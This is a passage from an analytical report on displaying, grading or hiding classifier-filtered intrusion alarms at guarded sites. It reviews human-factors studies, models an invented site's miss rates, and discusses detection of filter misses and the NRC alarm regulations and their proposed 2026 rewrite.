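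Together, these experiments make it fairly likely that grades reduce wasted responses when people can't easily verify an alarm. The evidence that grades help people catch more of the events the system underrated is much weaker. People did catch those events in the Berlin condition with pictures, but a binary system with a low cut-off worked nearly as well there.

### Baggage screening

X-ray screening resembles video assessment more closely than repairing containers does, because screeners search ambiguous images with the help of automated advice. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared three ways of presenting that advice, one of which hid images from the screener.

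Eighteen graduate students at Tsinghua University had up to nine seconds to check each image of a bag. Thirty percent of the images contained a forbidden item, such as a knife or a gun. A binary alarm marked each image "Danger" or "Safe". A graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for images about which the system was less confident. In the third mode, the system dimmed and hid the "Safe" images, so the students rechecked only those marked "Danger". Each student checked 100 images in each of the three modes. The system was correct on 70%, 80% or 90% of images, with six students at each level.

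With the most accurate system, students did significantly worse with the graded alarm than with the binary one. The system alone had a d′ of 2.56. Students with the binary alarm reached roughly 2.8, about 11% higher, but those with the graded alarm reached only 1.87, so they would have done better by copying the system's verdicts. At 70% and 80% accuracy, performance with the two alarms did not differ significantly, although Zhou recommends graded alarms for less accurate systems.

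This result is a reason not to assume that real operators gain from every extra bit of information about the score, as the ideal operator of the previous section does. Zhou estimates that most of the students had a d′ of about 2 without help. By Meyer and Kuchar's approximation, someone with that ability and a binary alarm with a d′ of 2.56 could reach about 3.0, so the students with the binary alarm came close to the limit. Knowing the exact score could have raised the limit to about 3.2, but the students who received more information than the binary alarm provided had a d′ about one unit lower than those with the binary alarm. Zhou suggests that the ambiguous messages added stress and confusion while offering little useful information. With six students per group, one or two who misunderstood the messages could have had a large effect on the average, so the study needs to be repeated before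 anyone bases a design on it.

Zhou left the hidden mode out of the comparison of d′ because hiding images changes the set on which the screener decides. This omits the comparison most relevant to alarm stations. Counting the forbidden items that got past both the system and the student would have allowed a fair comparison of all three modes. The system's accuracy still determines the minimum number of forbidden items that would be missed in the hidden mode. The system would hide about 9 of the 30 forbidden items at 70% accuracy, 6 at 80% and 3 at 90%, but at 90% the student would have to examine only about 34 of 100 images.

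Software can also draw a screener's attention to the wrong place. In another experiment, cabin-baggage screeners used an explosives detector that sometimes marked a harmless part of a bag with a knife or gun elsewhere in it. They missed more knives when it did. A classifier that draws a box around a deer might likewise make an operator less likely to notice a person at the edge of the picture, even if the alarm has a high grade and the operator opens the clip.

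In interviews after the session, students who had used Zhou's 70% system called the hidden mode unacceptable and felt they had to check every image marked "Safe". Students with the 90% system grew confident in the hidden mode as they watched it perform consistently, and were willing to follow its advice. They also rated it highest for trust, although the comparison was too small for most of the differences to reach significance. Their confidence was based on the images they could see, since the three forbidden items in the hidden set would never have been shown for review.

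## Do the results hold when intrusions are rare and scores are wrong?

In the Berlin experiments, 30 of every 100 containers were faulty, and the students learned in advance how far to trust each colour. Operators at a guarded site have neither advantage, because years may pass between real intrusions and a score may mean something different in winter than in summer.

### Two hundred and forty-six nuisance alarms marked "very probable"

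At the invented site, alarms that score above 3 get the top grade, "very probable". Half of all intrusions score that high, but only about one nuisance alarm in 740 does. Because the site has 182,500 nuisance alarms a year, the top grade still includes, each year, about 246 nuisance alarms and an average of half an intrusion.

| Grade | Nuisance alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
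| Very probable | 246 | 1 in 500 |
| Probable | 11,900 | 1 in 28,000 |
| Possible | 79,100 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| Unlikely | 91,250 | 1 in 68 million |

Even in the top grade, only 0.2% of alarms are real. Raising the grade's boundary doesn't help much, because for half of its alarms to be real, the grade would have to start at a score of about 5.3, and only about one intrusion in 93 scores that high.

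In Berlin, students without pictures repaired 99% of the containers marked red, and 88% of the red alerts were real. The red light was about 16 times as probable for a faulty container as for a good one. The top grade at the invented site is much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 370, but its alarms are over 400 times less likely to be real, entirely because the base rate is lower. We can therefore infer little from the 99% about how operators would treat a top grade that is nearly always wrong.

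Some experiments varied the base rate, but none made real alarms nearly this rare. In the cry-wolf experiments by Manzey and colleagues, one in ten alarms was real even in the group with the fewest real alarms. Students in that group kept checking nearly every alarm as long as checks were easy and the workload was moderate. Top-grade alarms at the invented site would arrive about twice every three days and take two hours a year to assess, so operators would probably keep opening them. It is less certain that they would still recognise a person in a poor picture after hundreds of clips of deer and rain.

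### Searching for things that are almost never there

Psychologists have studied rare targets in visual search, where people look through images for something such as a weapon or a tumour. As targets become rarer, people miss a larger share of them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate four-fold. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

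Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches where 1% to 30% of images contained a target against searches where 40% to 60% did. Rarity had no reliable effect on how well people could tell targets from harmless images, but it made them demand more evidence before reporting a target. This shift averaged 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Shifts were bigger in smaller studies, a sign of possible publication bias, so the true figure may be lower.

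Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of images, and few studies went below 1%. The prevalence in the top grade at the invented site is 0.2%. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grew with the gap in prevalence, but nobody knows how far the trend continues.

The search task most like an alarm station's is continuous monitoring, in which targets can appear at any time. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, participants again missed rare targets more often and detected them more slowly, although the sessions lasted only 7 to 15 minutes.

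Rarity made people more reluctant to report a target, especially in studies that told them after every image whether they had been right. According to Caruso and colleagues, when experts and novices had to identify cancerous blood cells, rarity made both groups more reluctant to report one if they received feedback, but had no significant effect if they did not. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that rarity can even make people readier to report a target. An alarm station operator is more like the people with feedback, because most clips show a harmless cause and so confirm that dismissing the alarm was right. The operator also knows that intrusions almost never happen, whereas people in a laboratory may have to guess how common targets are.

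The invented site shows how much harm this reluctance could do. The earlier comparison of displays assumed that the operator treats a missed intruder as 182,500 times as bad as a needless dispatch. Suppose instead that, after many harmless alarms, the operator acts as if a miss were only 1,000 times as bad but otherwise uses the evidence perfectly.

| What the operator sees | Intrusions acted on, miss counted as 182,500 dispatches | Intrusions acted on, miss counted as 1,000 dispatches |
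|---|---|---|
| Every alarm, no score | 84% | 5% |
| Only alarms above 1.5 | 92% | 36% |
| Every alarm, in four grades | 96% | 57% |

The reluctant operator gains far more from graded alarms than the ideal operator did. A "very probable" label overcomes much of the reluctance, while a screen that hides low-scoring alarms makes the best alarms look the same as the others it shows. This fits research on computer-aided detection, in which software marks suspicious areas in medical scans. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* describes accurate cues as one way to reduce misses of rare targets.

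The gain comes entirely from the highest scores, however. Of the intrusions that score below 1.5, the reluctant operator acts on about one in 190. Rarity therefore strengthens the argument for marking the highest scores but weakens the argument that operators will catch low-scoring intrusions.

### What the labels should mean

A label such as "probable intrusion" can describe either the evidence or the chance that an intruder is there. The evidence is expressed by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more the alarm looks like an intrusion than like a nuisance alarm. The chance of an intruder is the posterior probability, which also depends on the base rate. At the invented site, "very probable" fairly describes a likelihood ratio of 370, but it is false as a description of the chance of an intruder, which is 1 in 500.

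An operator who reads the label as the probability of an intruder will find it wrong about 499 times in 500 and may conclude that the classifier is useless. Wording such as "strong resemblance to an intruder" would still be true no matter how many nuisance alarms had that label.

A display could print the chance instead, but people tend to overestimate small chances. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, use a standard formula for this tendency, by which a chance of 0.2% feels like about 1.2%. They propose changing the printed number so that it feels right, and in their experiments this brought people's decisions closer to the model's predictions. Here it would mean printing about 1 in 6,000 when the truth is 1 in 500. A site that did so would knowingly give its operators a false number, which they might later use in a report or an investigation.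 The participants were also judging rain and loans, where both outcomes are common, whereas intrusions are rare.

Labels can also give an action, such as "assess now" or "assess when free". Such labels depend on how serious a miss would be as well as on the chance of an intrusion, so they suit a site where even a 1-in-500 chance justifies an immediate look.

*The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) compared stronger and weaker wordings of a warning. In the study, 152 students each searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. A simulated aid flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the 270 harmless images. The flag read "Cancer Present" for some students and "Cancer Likely" for others. On the remaining images, some students saw no message, while others saw "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

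Students missed more cancers when every image carried a message, and they missed the fewest when flagged images were marked "Cancer Present" and the others had no message. False alarms did not differ between the groups. Students also told cancers from harmless images better with "Present" than with "Likely". Similarly, *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which hedged answers from an AI lowered people's confidence and their acceptance of its answers without making them more accurate.

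This suggests that a graded display should mark the high-scoring alarms and leave the low-scoring ones on screen unmarked. An operator could still work out that an unmarked alarm had scored low, but the display would not prompt them to dismiss it. The evidence is modest because different students saw each version, no group worked without the aid, and the group that saw only the "Cancer Likely" message missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain.

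The advantage of "Cancer Present" is harder to generalize to security alarms. The message was false 82% of the time, but the students saw it for only half an hour, while a security operator would see similar messages proved false for years.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen, so that events it gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. Many classifiers are not calibrated, and neural networks tend to be overconfident. Nizri and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a 90% chance of rain on days when it rains only 70% of the time.

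Engineers usually correct inaccurate scores by comparing past scores with outcomes and fitting an adjustment. Nizri and colleagues tried several methods on their rain model, and the best cut the average gap between stated and actual frequencies from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8. They had about 145,000 daily weather records from a country where rain is common.

A guarded site has many nuisance alarms and hardly any intrusions. To estimate what share of a grade's alarms are real, to within about a third, it would need roughly ten real intrusions in that grade. At one intrusion a year, the invented site would take 20 years to collect them for "very probable", 150 years for "possible" and over 7,000 years for "unlikely". Nobody can therefore check the grades that would contain the intrusions a filter missed.

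The base rate is just as uncertain. Ten years without an intrusion are compatible with one every three or four years and with one a century, so this uncertainty alone could make any printed probability wrong by a factor of 30. Training data can add a much larger error. If half the training clips showed intruders, an output of "90%" assumes that half of all alarms are real. At the invented site, the same alarm has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being real.

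The likelihood ratio is easier to estimate because it doesn't depend on the base rate. A month of ordinary operation gives about 15,000 nuisance scores. Intruder scores have to come from staged tests, so they cover only the people and movements that the testers thought of. A real adversary trying not to be noticed may score lower than any of them. So a site has good grounds for labels that describe resemblance, but much weaker ones for labels that give a probability.

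### When every score drops by one

Scores can also drift after calibration. Low winter sun, snow or bare trees can change what a camera sees, and a replacement camera may show the same fence differently. A classifier moved to a new site has to score images that differ in all these ways at once.

Suppose a new camera at the invented site lowers every score by 1, as fog did in the earlier example, but the operator can still see the video just as clearly. Nobody changes the cut-offs, and the operator trusts the grades as much as before.

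| What the operator sees | Intrusions acted on before the change | Intrusions acted on after it |
|---|---|---|
| Every alarm, no score | 84% | 84% |
| Only alarms above 1.5 | 92% | 68% |
| Four grades, operator opens every clip | 96% | 83% |
| Four grades, operator opens only the top two | 92% | 68% |

Hiding alarms loses the most, because the operator can do nothing about the extra intrusions that the filter now removes. Showing grades loses about half as much if the operator opens every clip, but showing the lower two grades has no benefit if the operator skips them. After the change, an operator with no scores does as well as one with grades, but makes 79 needless dispatches a day.

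Site staff might mistake the drift for an improvement. With hiding, the number of nuisance alarms on the screen falls from 33 a day to 3, as it might in a spell of good weather. An engineer who checked the scores of all alarms, including hidden ones, would see the average nuisance score drop by 1 within a day and could move the cut-offs. This check fails if the drift lowers only the scores of people, because the daily record then looks normal.

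### One intruder with a score of −0.2

If an intruder climbs the fence at the hypothetical site and the classifier scores the alarm at −0.2, slightly below the average nuisance alarm, a screen that hides low scores will not display it, even with a very cautious cut-off of 0. Someone would see the alarm only by opening the log.

With a ranked list, the outcome depends on how many alarms are waiting. Alarms normally arrive about every three minutes and take 30 seconds each to assess, so the intruder's alarm is usually alone on the list, and the operator opens it and judges it from the video. In the earlier burst of 40 alarms, about 23 nuisance alarms would score higher than the intruder's. The operator would finish assessing the intrusion after about 12 minutes, but the guards in the worked example needed the answer within five.

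A graded display shows the alarm at once and marks it "unlikely". With video of ordinary quality, an ideal operator would act on 84% of intruders like this one without seeing a score, but on only 2.5% after seeing the mark. The operator is reasoning correctly, because the mark is good evidence about most alarms and happens to be misleading about this one. Real operators would probably do better here, since people tend to adjust too little to a warning. If they adjusted only half as much as they should, they would act on about 32%.

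On a quiet night, then, this intruder is less likely to get through when the operator has a plain ranked list than a graded display, because the list doesn't label the alarm as unlikely to be real. Leaving low-scoring alarms unmarked on the graded display might recover part of that advantage.

### People shown misleading confidence

Recent experiments have tested what people do when an AI's stated confidence is wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to name the city in a photograph. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%.

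The underconfident AI is the closest match to a classifier that gives real intruders low scores. People rejected its correct advice 83% of the time, compared with 73% for the calibrated AI. Its help raised their accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for the calibrated AI, so a ten-point gap in average confidence removed almost half the benefit. Only 29% of the group noticed that the AI was underconfident.

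In a second experiment, another 126 people received feedback on every answer during training and learned whether the AI was over- or underconfident. This time, 76% of the group with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. But the group also trusted the AI's predictions less than the first group had and still rejected good advice, so their results did not improve significantly. Warning a site's operators about unreliable low scores might likewise make them trust the high scores less.

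People can sometimes learn to correct a misleading score. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people use only an AI's confidence to judge whether it was right. With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. With an underconfident one, it rose from 62% to 88%. When the researchers reversed the scale, so that low confidence meant the AI was probably right, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

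These participants had 50 trials with immediate feedback, and the AI was wrong in half of them. An operator at the invented site would need 25 years to see as many intrusions, and would not learn of an intruder dismissed by mistake. The reversed scale is also the condition that most resembles facing an adversary who scores lower than the average nuisance alarm, and participants found it hardest even with constant feedback.

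In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people answered questions with AI help, the AI's stated confidence only weakly predicted whether they switched to its answer, and the quality of its explanations mattered more. An alarm grade may have more influence, because an operator with a long list of alarms has little other information before opening a clip.

### A study with no analysts in it

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) reports much larger effects than these for computer security alerts. The study compared three displays for analysts who must escalate or close each alert. The first showed only the predicted label, the second showed raw confidence scores, and the third showed calibrated confidence with a level of uncertainty and a recommendation based on costs. With one of the two classifiers, the number of missed attacks was 23,693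 for the label alone, 32,490 for raw confidence and 2,286 for the third display.

Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated the analysts with fixed rules and did not test the displays on people. The rules escalated an alert at a score of 0.5 for the plain label, 0.7 for raw confidence and 0.09 for the third display. The result shows that a lower cut-off misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms (20,396, against 12,959 for the plain label). It does not show how people respond to a confidence display. They describe a study with 40 human participants but leave it for future work.

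One safeguard in the simulation also had no effect. The third display was supposed to escalate uncertain alerts even when they fell below the cut-off of 0.09, but the paper defines uncertain alerts as those with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, so none of them fell below it.

The third display is still based on a reasonable idea. It applies the textbook cut-off rule to a probability, which gives a cut-off of 0.09 when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. But the rule needs calibrated probabilities, and a guarded site has too few intrusions to calibrate them.

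### Looking before seeing the grade

Delaying a score can also limit the damage when it is wrong. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), people who searched a mammogram before seeing an aid's cues missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw the cues with the image, and they did not raise more false alarms. When the cues were optional, few people used them.

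At an alarm station, the operator could record a first judgement of each clip before the grade appeared, and look again if the two disagreed. During a storm, this loses the main benefit of grades, which is showing the operator which clip to open first. On a quiet night, when the operator opens every clip anyway, it adds a few seconds per alarm. It would also keep the operator from dismissing an intruder's alarm because of a low grade, provided that the operator does not change a correct first judgement after seeing it.

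## How a filter's miss comes to light under each design

A site may discover a filter's miss while the intruder is still on the way to the target and guards can act, or weeks later, when engineers can only correct the classifier before the next intrusion. Each display design leaves a different record of the miss and shows it to different people.

### The trace of a missed intruder

An intruder at the invented site scores below 1.5 about once in 15 years. In the worked example from Bandlow and colleagues, the operator has five minutes to recognise the intruder.

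| Design | Trace of the miss | Who sees it, and when | Can the guards still act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | None in the alarm system | Investigators, if someone finds damage and a separate recorder kept the footage | No |
| Retrievable suppression | An entry in a closed list | Whoever opens the list, usually after the event | Only if the operator opens it within minutes |
| Ranking | A line low in the list | The operator, on reaching it | Usually on a quiet night, often not in a burst of alarms |
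| Graded display | A line marked "possible" or "unlikely" | The operator, at once | Yes, if the operator opens the clip and believes the video |

Deletion also makes the cause of a miss hard to find. If a guard later discovers a cut fence, investigators with no record of the alarm can't tell whether the sensor failed or the filter discarded its signal, so they might replace a working sensor.

Retrievable suppression keeps the evidence of a miss, but the operator has to look for it, and busy operators at Halden and elsewhere rarely opened alarms that were out of view. It is therefore much better than deletion for investigating an intrusion afterwards, but barely better for stopping the intruder.

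An ideal operator who opens every clip on the four-grade display would act on about half of the intrusions that score below 1.5. About once in 30 years, the guards would find an intruder after a low-grade alarm, giving the site proof of a filter miss within minutes. The reluctant operator of the previous section would act on only one such intrusion in 190.

When an operator dismisses a real intrusion on a graded display, the log records the alarm along with a trained operator's verdict that the cause was harmless. A reviewer then has less reason to reopen that entry than one nobody has assessed. A graded display therefore gives the site a better chance of catching a filter's miss at the time, but a miss that the operator also dismisses is harder to find afterwards.

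An intruder may also trip a second sensor further in, but the same person in the same weather will probably get similar scores from the classifier both times. If the correlation between the scores were 0.8, both would fall below 1.5 for about 1 intruder in 30, hiding both alarms. That is about half as many intruders as a single sensor would miss. If the scores were independent, both alarms would be hidden for only about 1 intruder in 220.

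### Hidden alarms have no labels

Engineers judge a classifier by comparing its scores with the known causes of alarms. When the invented site hides alarms that score below 1.5, its operators establish the cause of 33 alarms a day, and nobody does so for the other 467. Over 150 years the site would have about 150 intrusions, and the filter would hide ten of them. If operators recognised all the others, the records would contain 140 known intrusions, all with scores above the cut-off.

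The classifier would seem to have a perfect hit rate even if it had hidden 50 intrusions instead of ten. Medical researchers call this verification bias, in which a test looks better than it is because only patients with a positive result get the definitive examination. Zhou's students became confident in the hidden mode from the same kind of one-sided evidence.

Retraining can then repeat the error. Engineers may train the next version only on alarms that operators have assessed, which leaves it no examples of intrusions that scored below 1.5. Or they may label every hidden alarm a nuisance, because nearly all of them are. Over 15 years, that would add about 2.5 million correct labels and one wrong one. The wrong label would still matter, because the site would have only 15 real intrusions to train on and one of them would be labeled a nuisance. Staged intrusions can be mislabeled in the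 same way unless the testers enter the true cause themselves.

Ranking and graded displays produce a label for every alarm the operator opens, but on a graded display the operator has already seen the classifier's rating. The ideal operator dismisses 97.5% of intrusions marked "unlikely", and each dismissal becomes a "nuisance" label that seems to confirm the low score. If engineers retrain on those labels, the next version will give similar intruders even lower scores.

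Asking operators to judge alarms before they see the grade, as Kunar did with mammograms, would produce labels that don't depend on the score. A site could do this for only a random sample, such as a tenth of its alarms or 50 a day, and engineers could use those labels to measure the classifier's performance.

### Reviewing a sample of hidden alarms

A site that hides alarms could have someone review a random 5% of them. At the invented site, that would mean 23 clips a day, or about 12 minutes of work. The filter there hides a real intrusion about once every 15 years, and each one would have a 1 in 20 chance of being in the sample, so the review would find a real intruder about once in 300 years.

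A clean result is also weak evidence. A year of reviews covers about 8,500 clips. If none of them shows an intruder, the site can be 95% confident only that the filter hid fewer than about 60 intrusions that year, a limit presumably higher than any site manager suspected.

The reviewer could spend the same 12 minutes on the 23 hidden alarms closest to the cut-off, which score above about 1.2. If the bell-curve assumption holds, these would include 45% of hidden intrusions instead of 5%. Lowering the cut-off to 1.2 would be better, because the operator would spend the same 12 minutes on these alarms while the guards could still act.

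Random review is more useful for finding faults that are much more common than intrusions, such as a camera that has slipped out of position or a classifier that mistakes contractors in dark clothing for shadows. If the filter hides three clips of people a day, a 5% sample will include about one a week. These clips would reveal drift that lowers only the scores given to people, which the average nuisance score does not show. The sample also gives engineers fair training data, because they know that each reviewed alarm represents 20 hidden ones.

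The reviewer will have the same weaknesses as the operator, and perhaps a stronger expectation of finding nothing, since the classifier has already dismissed every clip. Removing the scores and mixing in some displayed alarms would help. Adding clips of staged intrusions would also show how many the reviewer overlooks. The case for random review rests on arithmetic, and none of the laboratory experiments described earlier tested it.

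### Staged intrusions

Testers can measure the miss rate directly by staging intrusions that trip a sensor and checking whether each alarm reaches the operator. If the filter hides a share p of these intrusions, the chance of n trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no misses can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Because ln 0.05 ≈ −3, the highest miss rate they can't rule out is about 3/n.

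| Trials without a miss | Highest miss rate that testers can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 140 | 2.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,200 | 0.14% |

Thirty detections in 30 tests satisfy the NRC's target of 90% detection with 95% confidence. Taken together, the 140 staged attempts in the desert test of Deliberate Motion Analytics support a miss rate below 2.1%, but the attempts for any one kind of movement support only a rate below about 8%.

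Testers at the invented site would soon discover that a cut-off of 1.5 hides intrusions, because they would expect 20 misses in 300 trials. A cut-off of 0 hides only 0.13% of intrusions, so testers would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no misses in 300 trials. Confirming so low a rate would take some 2,200 trials without a miss. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 trials if there are no misses and about 475 if there is one.

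At one test a week, 300 trials take almost six years, and by then engineers will probably have retrained the classifier or replaced some of the cameras. They can save the clips and replay them through each new version in an afternoon, provided they never train the classifier on them. Old clips can't show how the classifier will perform with a new camera, so each camera change requires some new trials.

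Patrols could supply many more trials. Suppose guards on their rounds trip sensors ten times a day, and the classifier scores them as it scores intruders. Software could compare the site's log of where and when guards walked with the alarms on the screen, collecting 300 trials in a month. If every score dropped by 1, as with the new camera in the previous section, the filter would hide about three patrol alarms a day instead of two every three days, and staff could notice within a week. Guards walk upright and don't try to avoid attention, so these trials are weak evidence of how the classifier scores someone who tries to avoid it.

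A weekly walk test that only confirms that the sensor tripped would pass even if the filter hid the alarm, so testers have to check that the alarm appears on the operator's screen. If the operators don't know the test is coming, it also measures the joint miss rate.

### A second sensor and a visible count

Reviews and tests help the site correct its classifier, but they rarely stop the intruder who exposes the error. A second sensor can do that. Suppose each zone also has a sensor of a different kind that detects 90% of intruders, whatever the classifier's score. If the software displays any alarm that both sensors raise within 30 seconds of each other, the share of intrusions it hides falls from 6.7% to 0.7%.

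The added work depends on how often both sensors raise an alarm together by chance. If the second sensor also raises 500 nuisance alarms a day, spread evenly over 17 zones, about ten hidden alarms a day will reappear on the screen, adding five minutes of work. Wind and rain disturb both sensors at once, so the true number would be higher, especially in storms. The benefit shrinks if the sensors share a weakness. A second sensor that detects only half of the intruders whom the classifier underrates would leave 3.3% hidden.

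Russell's drone trials somewhat support this idea, since adding a radio-frequency detector raised detection with all three radars. However, those trials combined the sensors' data from the start, while an override would act only after the classifier gave a low score, so the gain may differ.

A simpler measure is to show the operator how many alarms the software has hidden. The NRC concluded from its control-room research in 2000 that operators need access to suppressed alarms, information about how reliable an alarm is, and a way to confirm that it is valid. A count gives operators a little information about reliability and, if clicking on it opens the list, some access to the suppressed alarms.

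A count of hidden alarms can't reveal that the software has hidden one real intruder. The invented site hides about 19 alarms an hour, and that number would vary by four or five from hour to hour by chance alone, so one more would go unnoticed. Drift is much easier to notice in the count of displayed alarms. If every score dropped by 1, displayed alarms would fall from 33 to 3 a day, as described in the previous section, while hidden alarms would rise from 467 to 497, which could happen on an ordinary windy day. A designer should therefore show both counts, or the share of alarms that the software hides, which would go from 93.3% to 99.4%. A count broken down by zone would also show an operator if the software was hiding everything from one stretch of fence.

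### What counts as an alarm under 10 CFR 73.55

Section 73.55(i) of the federal nuclear regulations covers detection and assessment at US power reactors. In the July 2026 text of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, intrusion detection equipment must announce alarms visibly and audibly in at least two continuously staffed alarm stations and indicate their type and location. The plant must assess every alarm and begin a response as its security plans and procedures direct. Operators in both stations must know how each alarm was closed, and the plant must keep a record of every alarm, its cause and how it was closed.

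Paragraph (i) does not mention classifiers or scores. Whether a plant may hide an alarm because of its score depends on when a sensor's signal becomes an alarm. On the plainest reading, that happens when the sensor trips. The table applies this reading to the four duties.

| Duty | Hiding | Ranking or graded display |
|---|---|---|
| Visible and audible annunciation | Fails for every hidden alarm | Complies if even the lowest-scoring alarm makes a sound |
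| Assessment of all alarms | Fails, unless the plant's procedures accept the score as an assessment | Complies if an operator assesses every alarm |
| Both operators know each disposition | Fails with deletion; doubtful with a list that nobody reads | Complies if the stations share their results |
| Record of each cause | Deletion leaves none; suppression can record the classifier's guess | The operator's finding |

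The sound requirement affects displays that show every alarm. The low-priority lists at Halden were silent, and a designer might want sound only for the top grades. But on this reading, each of the 500 daily alarms needs a sound, though the sounds could differ.

The regulation makes the plant responsible for assessing alarms and refers to the plant's own procedures. It does not explicitly require a person to judge each alarm, so a plant might argue that the classifier does the assessing. But the alarm stations must remain able to detect and assess alarms, and each needs a trained operator at all times. It is hard to see how two operators could know what happened to 467 alarms a day that software closed without notifying them. A summary at the end of each shift might satisfy an inspector, but it would not help either operator notice a mistake in time.

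The plant could instead argue that the classifier is part of the detection equipment. Radar and video software discard most of what they pick up, and nobody calls the discarded signals alarms. Deliberate Motion Analytics already works this way. An event with a low score would then never become an alarm, and none of the four duties would apply to it. The filter's misses would count as detection failures, so the plant would have to show that the sensors and software together detect enough intruders. That would make the staged trials part of the legal case.

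This definition also affects whether a site meets the guidance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *10 CFR 73, Physical Protection of Plants and Materials* lists Regulatory Guide 5.44, "Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems", as related guidance. The Commission's advice on perimeter alarms, as Horowitz summarises it, is to allow no more than two nuisance alarms per zone per day. The invented site's 500 nuisance alarms average 29 per zone across its 17 zones. Filtering at 1.5 leaves two per zone, which could just meet the limit. A plant that counted only the alarms that passed the filter could therefore comply by raising its cut-off, but each increase would hide more intrusions.

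Paragraph (i) also bars an operator from changing the status of a detection point without the knowledge and agreement of the operator in the other station. The drafters were presumably thinking of someone switching a sensor off. If operators could raise the cut-off for a noisy zone during a storm, the effect might be similar, and the same rule should apply. Software that lowered every score from a zone would have that effect without anyone's agreement.

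The system must also indicate automatically when one of its components fails. A classifier that has drifted still runs and may not report a fault, so a plant that relies on one would be wise to treat a sudden change in the share of hidden alarms as a possible failure.

Requiring two staffed stations helps the designs that show every alarm. One operator could start at the top of a ranked list and the other at the bottom. In the burst of 40 alarms, they would reach an intruder's alarm with a score of −0.2 after about eight and a half minutes instead of 12. This is still too late where the guards need an answer within five minutes, but soon enough at a site with stronger barriers. If both stations have the same filtered screen, the second operator can't see the hidden alarms either.

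### The proposed rewrite of 2026

In May 2025 an executive order directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its reactor security rules to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks. The Commission published its proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), in June 2026 and took comments until 27 July. The proposal would replace many detailed requirements with performance criteria, which set a result and let the plant choose how to achieve it. Plants would still have to detect, assess, interdict and neutralise threats. A plant that complies with section 73.55 when the final rule takes effect would not have to change anything.

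The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants to let plants choose their own surveillance and lighting technology for detection and assessment. The current rule requires at least 0.2 foot-candles of light, roughly ten times as bright as full moonlight, or low-light technology instead. The Commission argues that advanced systems have better range, accuracy and reliability than a person looking at a scene that dim. Its discussion of detection and assessment does not cover software that decides which alarms a person sees, or how a plant should measure the intrusions that such software hides. The press release, *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026), says plants could adopt "the latest technologies and security strategies" but does not mention artificial intelligence.

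Performance criteria could still make a filter easier to defend, since a plant could cite its test results instead of arguing over the word "alarm". Those results would also matter more. If an existing plant changed its programme under the new criteria, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would check through inspection whether the measures were adequate, so an inspector would need some way to know the filter's miss rate. Thirty trials without a miss would be weak evidence that a filter hides no more than one intrusion in a hundred.

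The proposal would also affect filters indirectly. It would drop the requirement for isolation zones, the clear strips beside a barrier, on the grounds that better detection technology has reduced the need for them. Some plants might then have more vegetation, animals and staff near their sensors, and so more nuisance alarms to filter. The proposal would also cut tactical response drills from four a year to two, and each guard would take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year. Drills that start with a real sensor trip also test the filter, and there would be fewer of them.

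A plant would be exempt from the rest of section 73.55, including its alarm requirements, if it could show, without relying on detection, guards or other active measures, that no attacker within the official threat definition could cause a large radioactive release. This exemption would most likely apply to new reactor designs, where a filter's mistakes would matter much less.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the proposal would let owners dramatically weaken their protection against attack, and that its aim is to save them money. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that favours nuclear power, expects many of the Commission's proposed rules to make licensing more efficient but wants guardrails. Its *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*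 still listed the security rewrite among the proposals on 3 September 2026.
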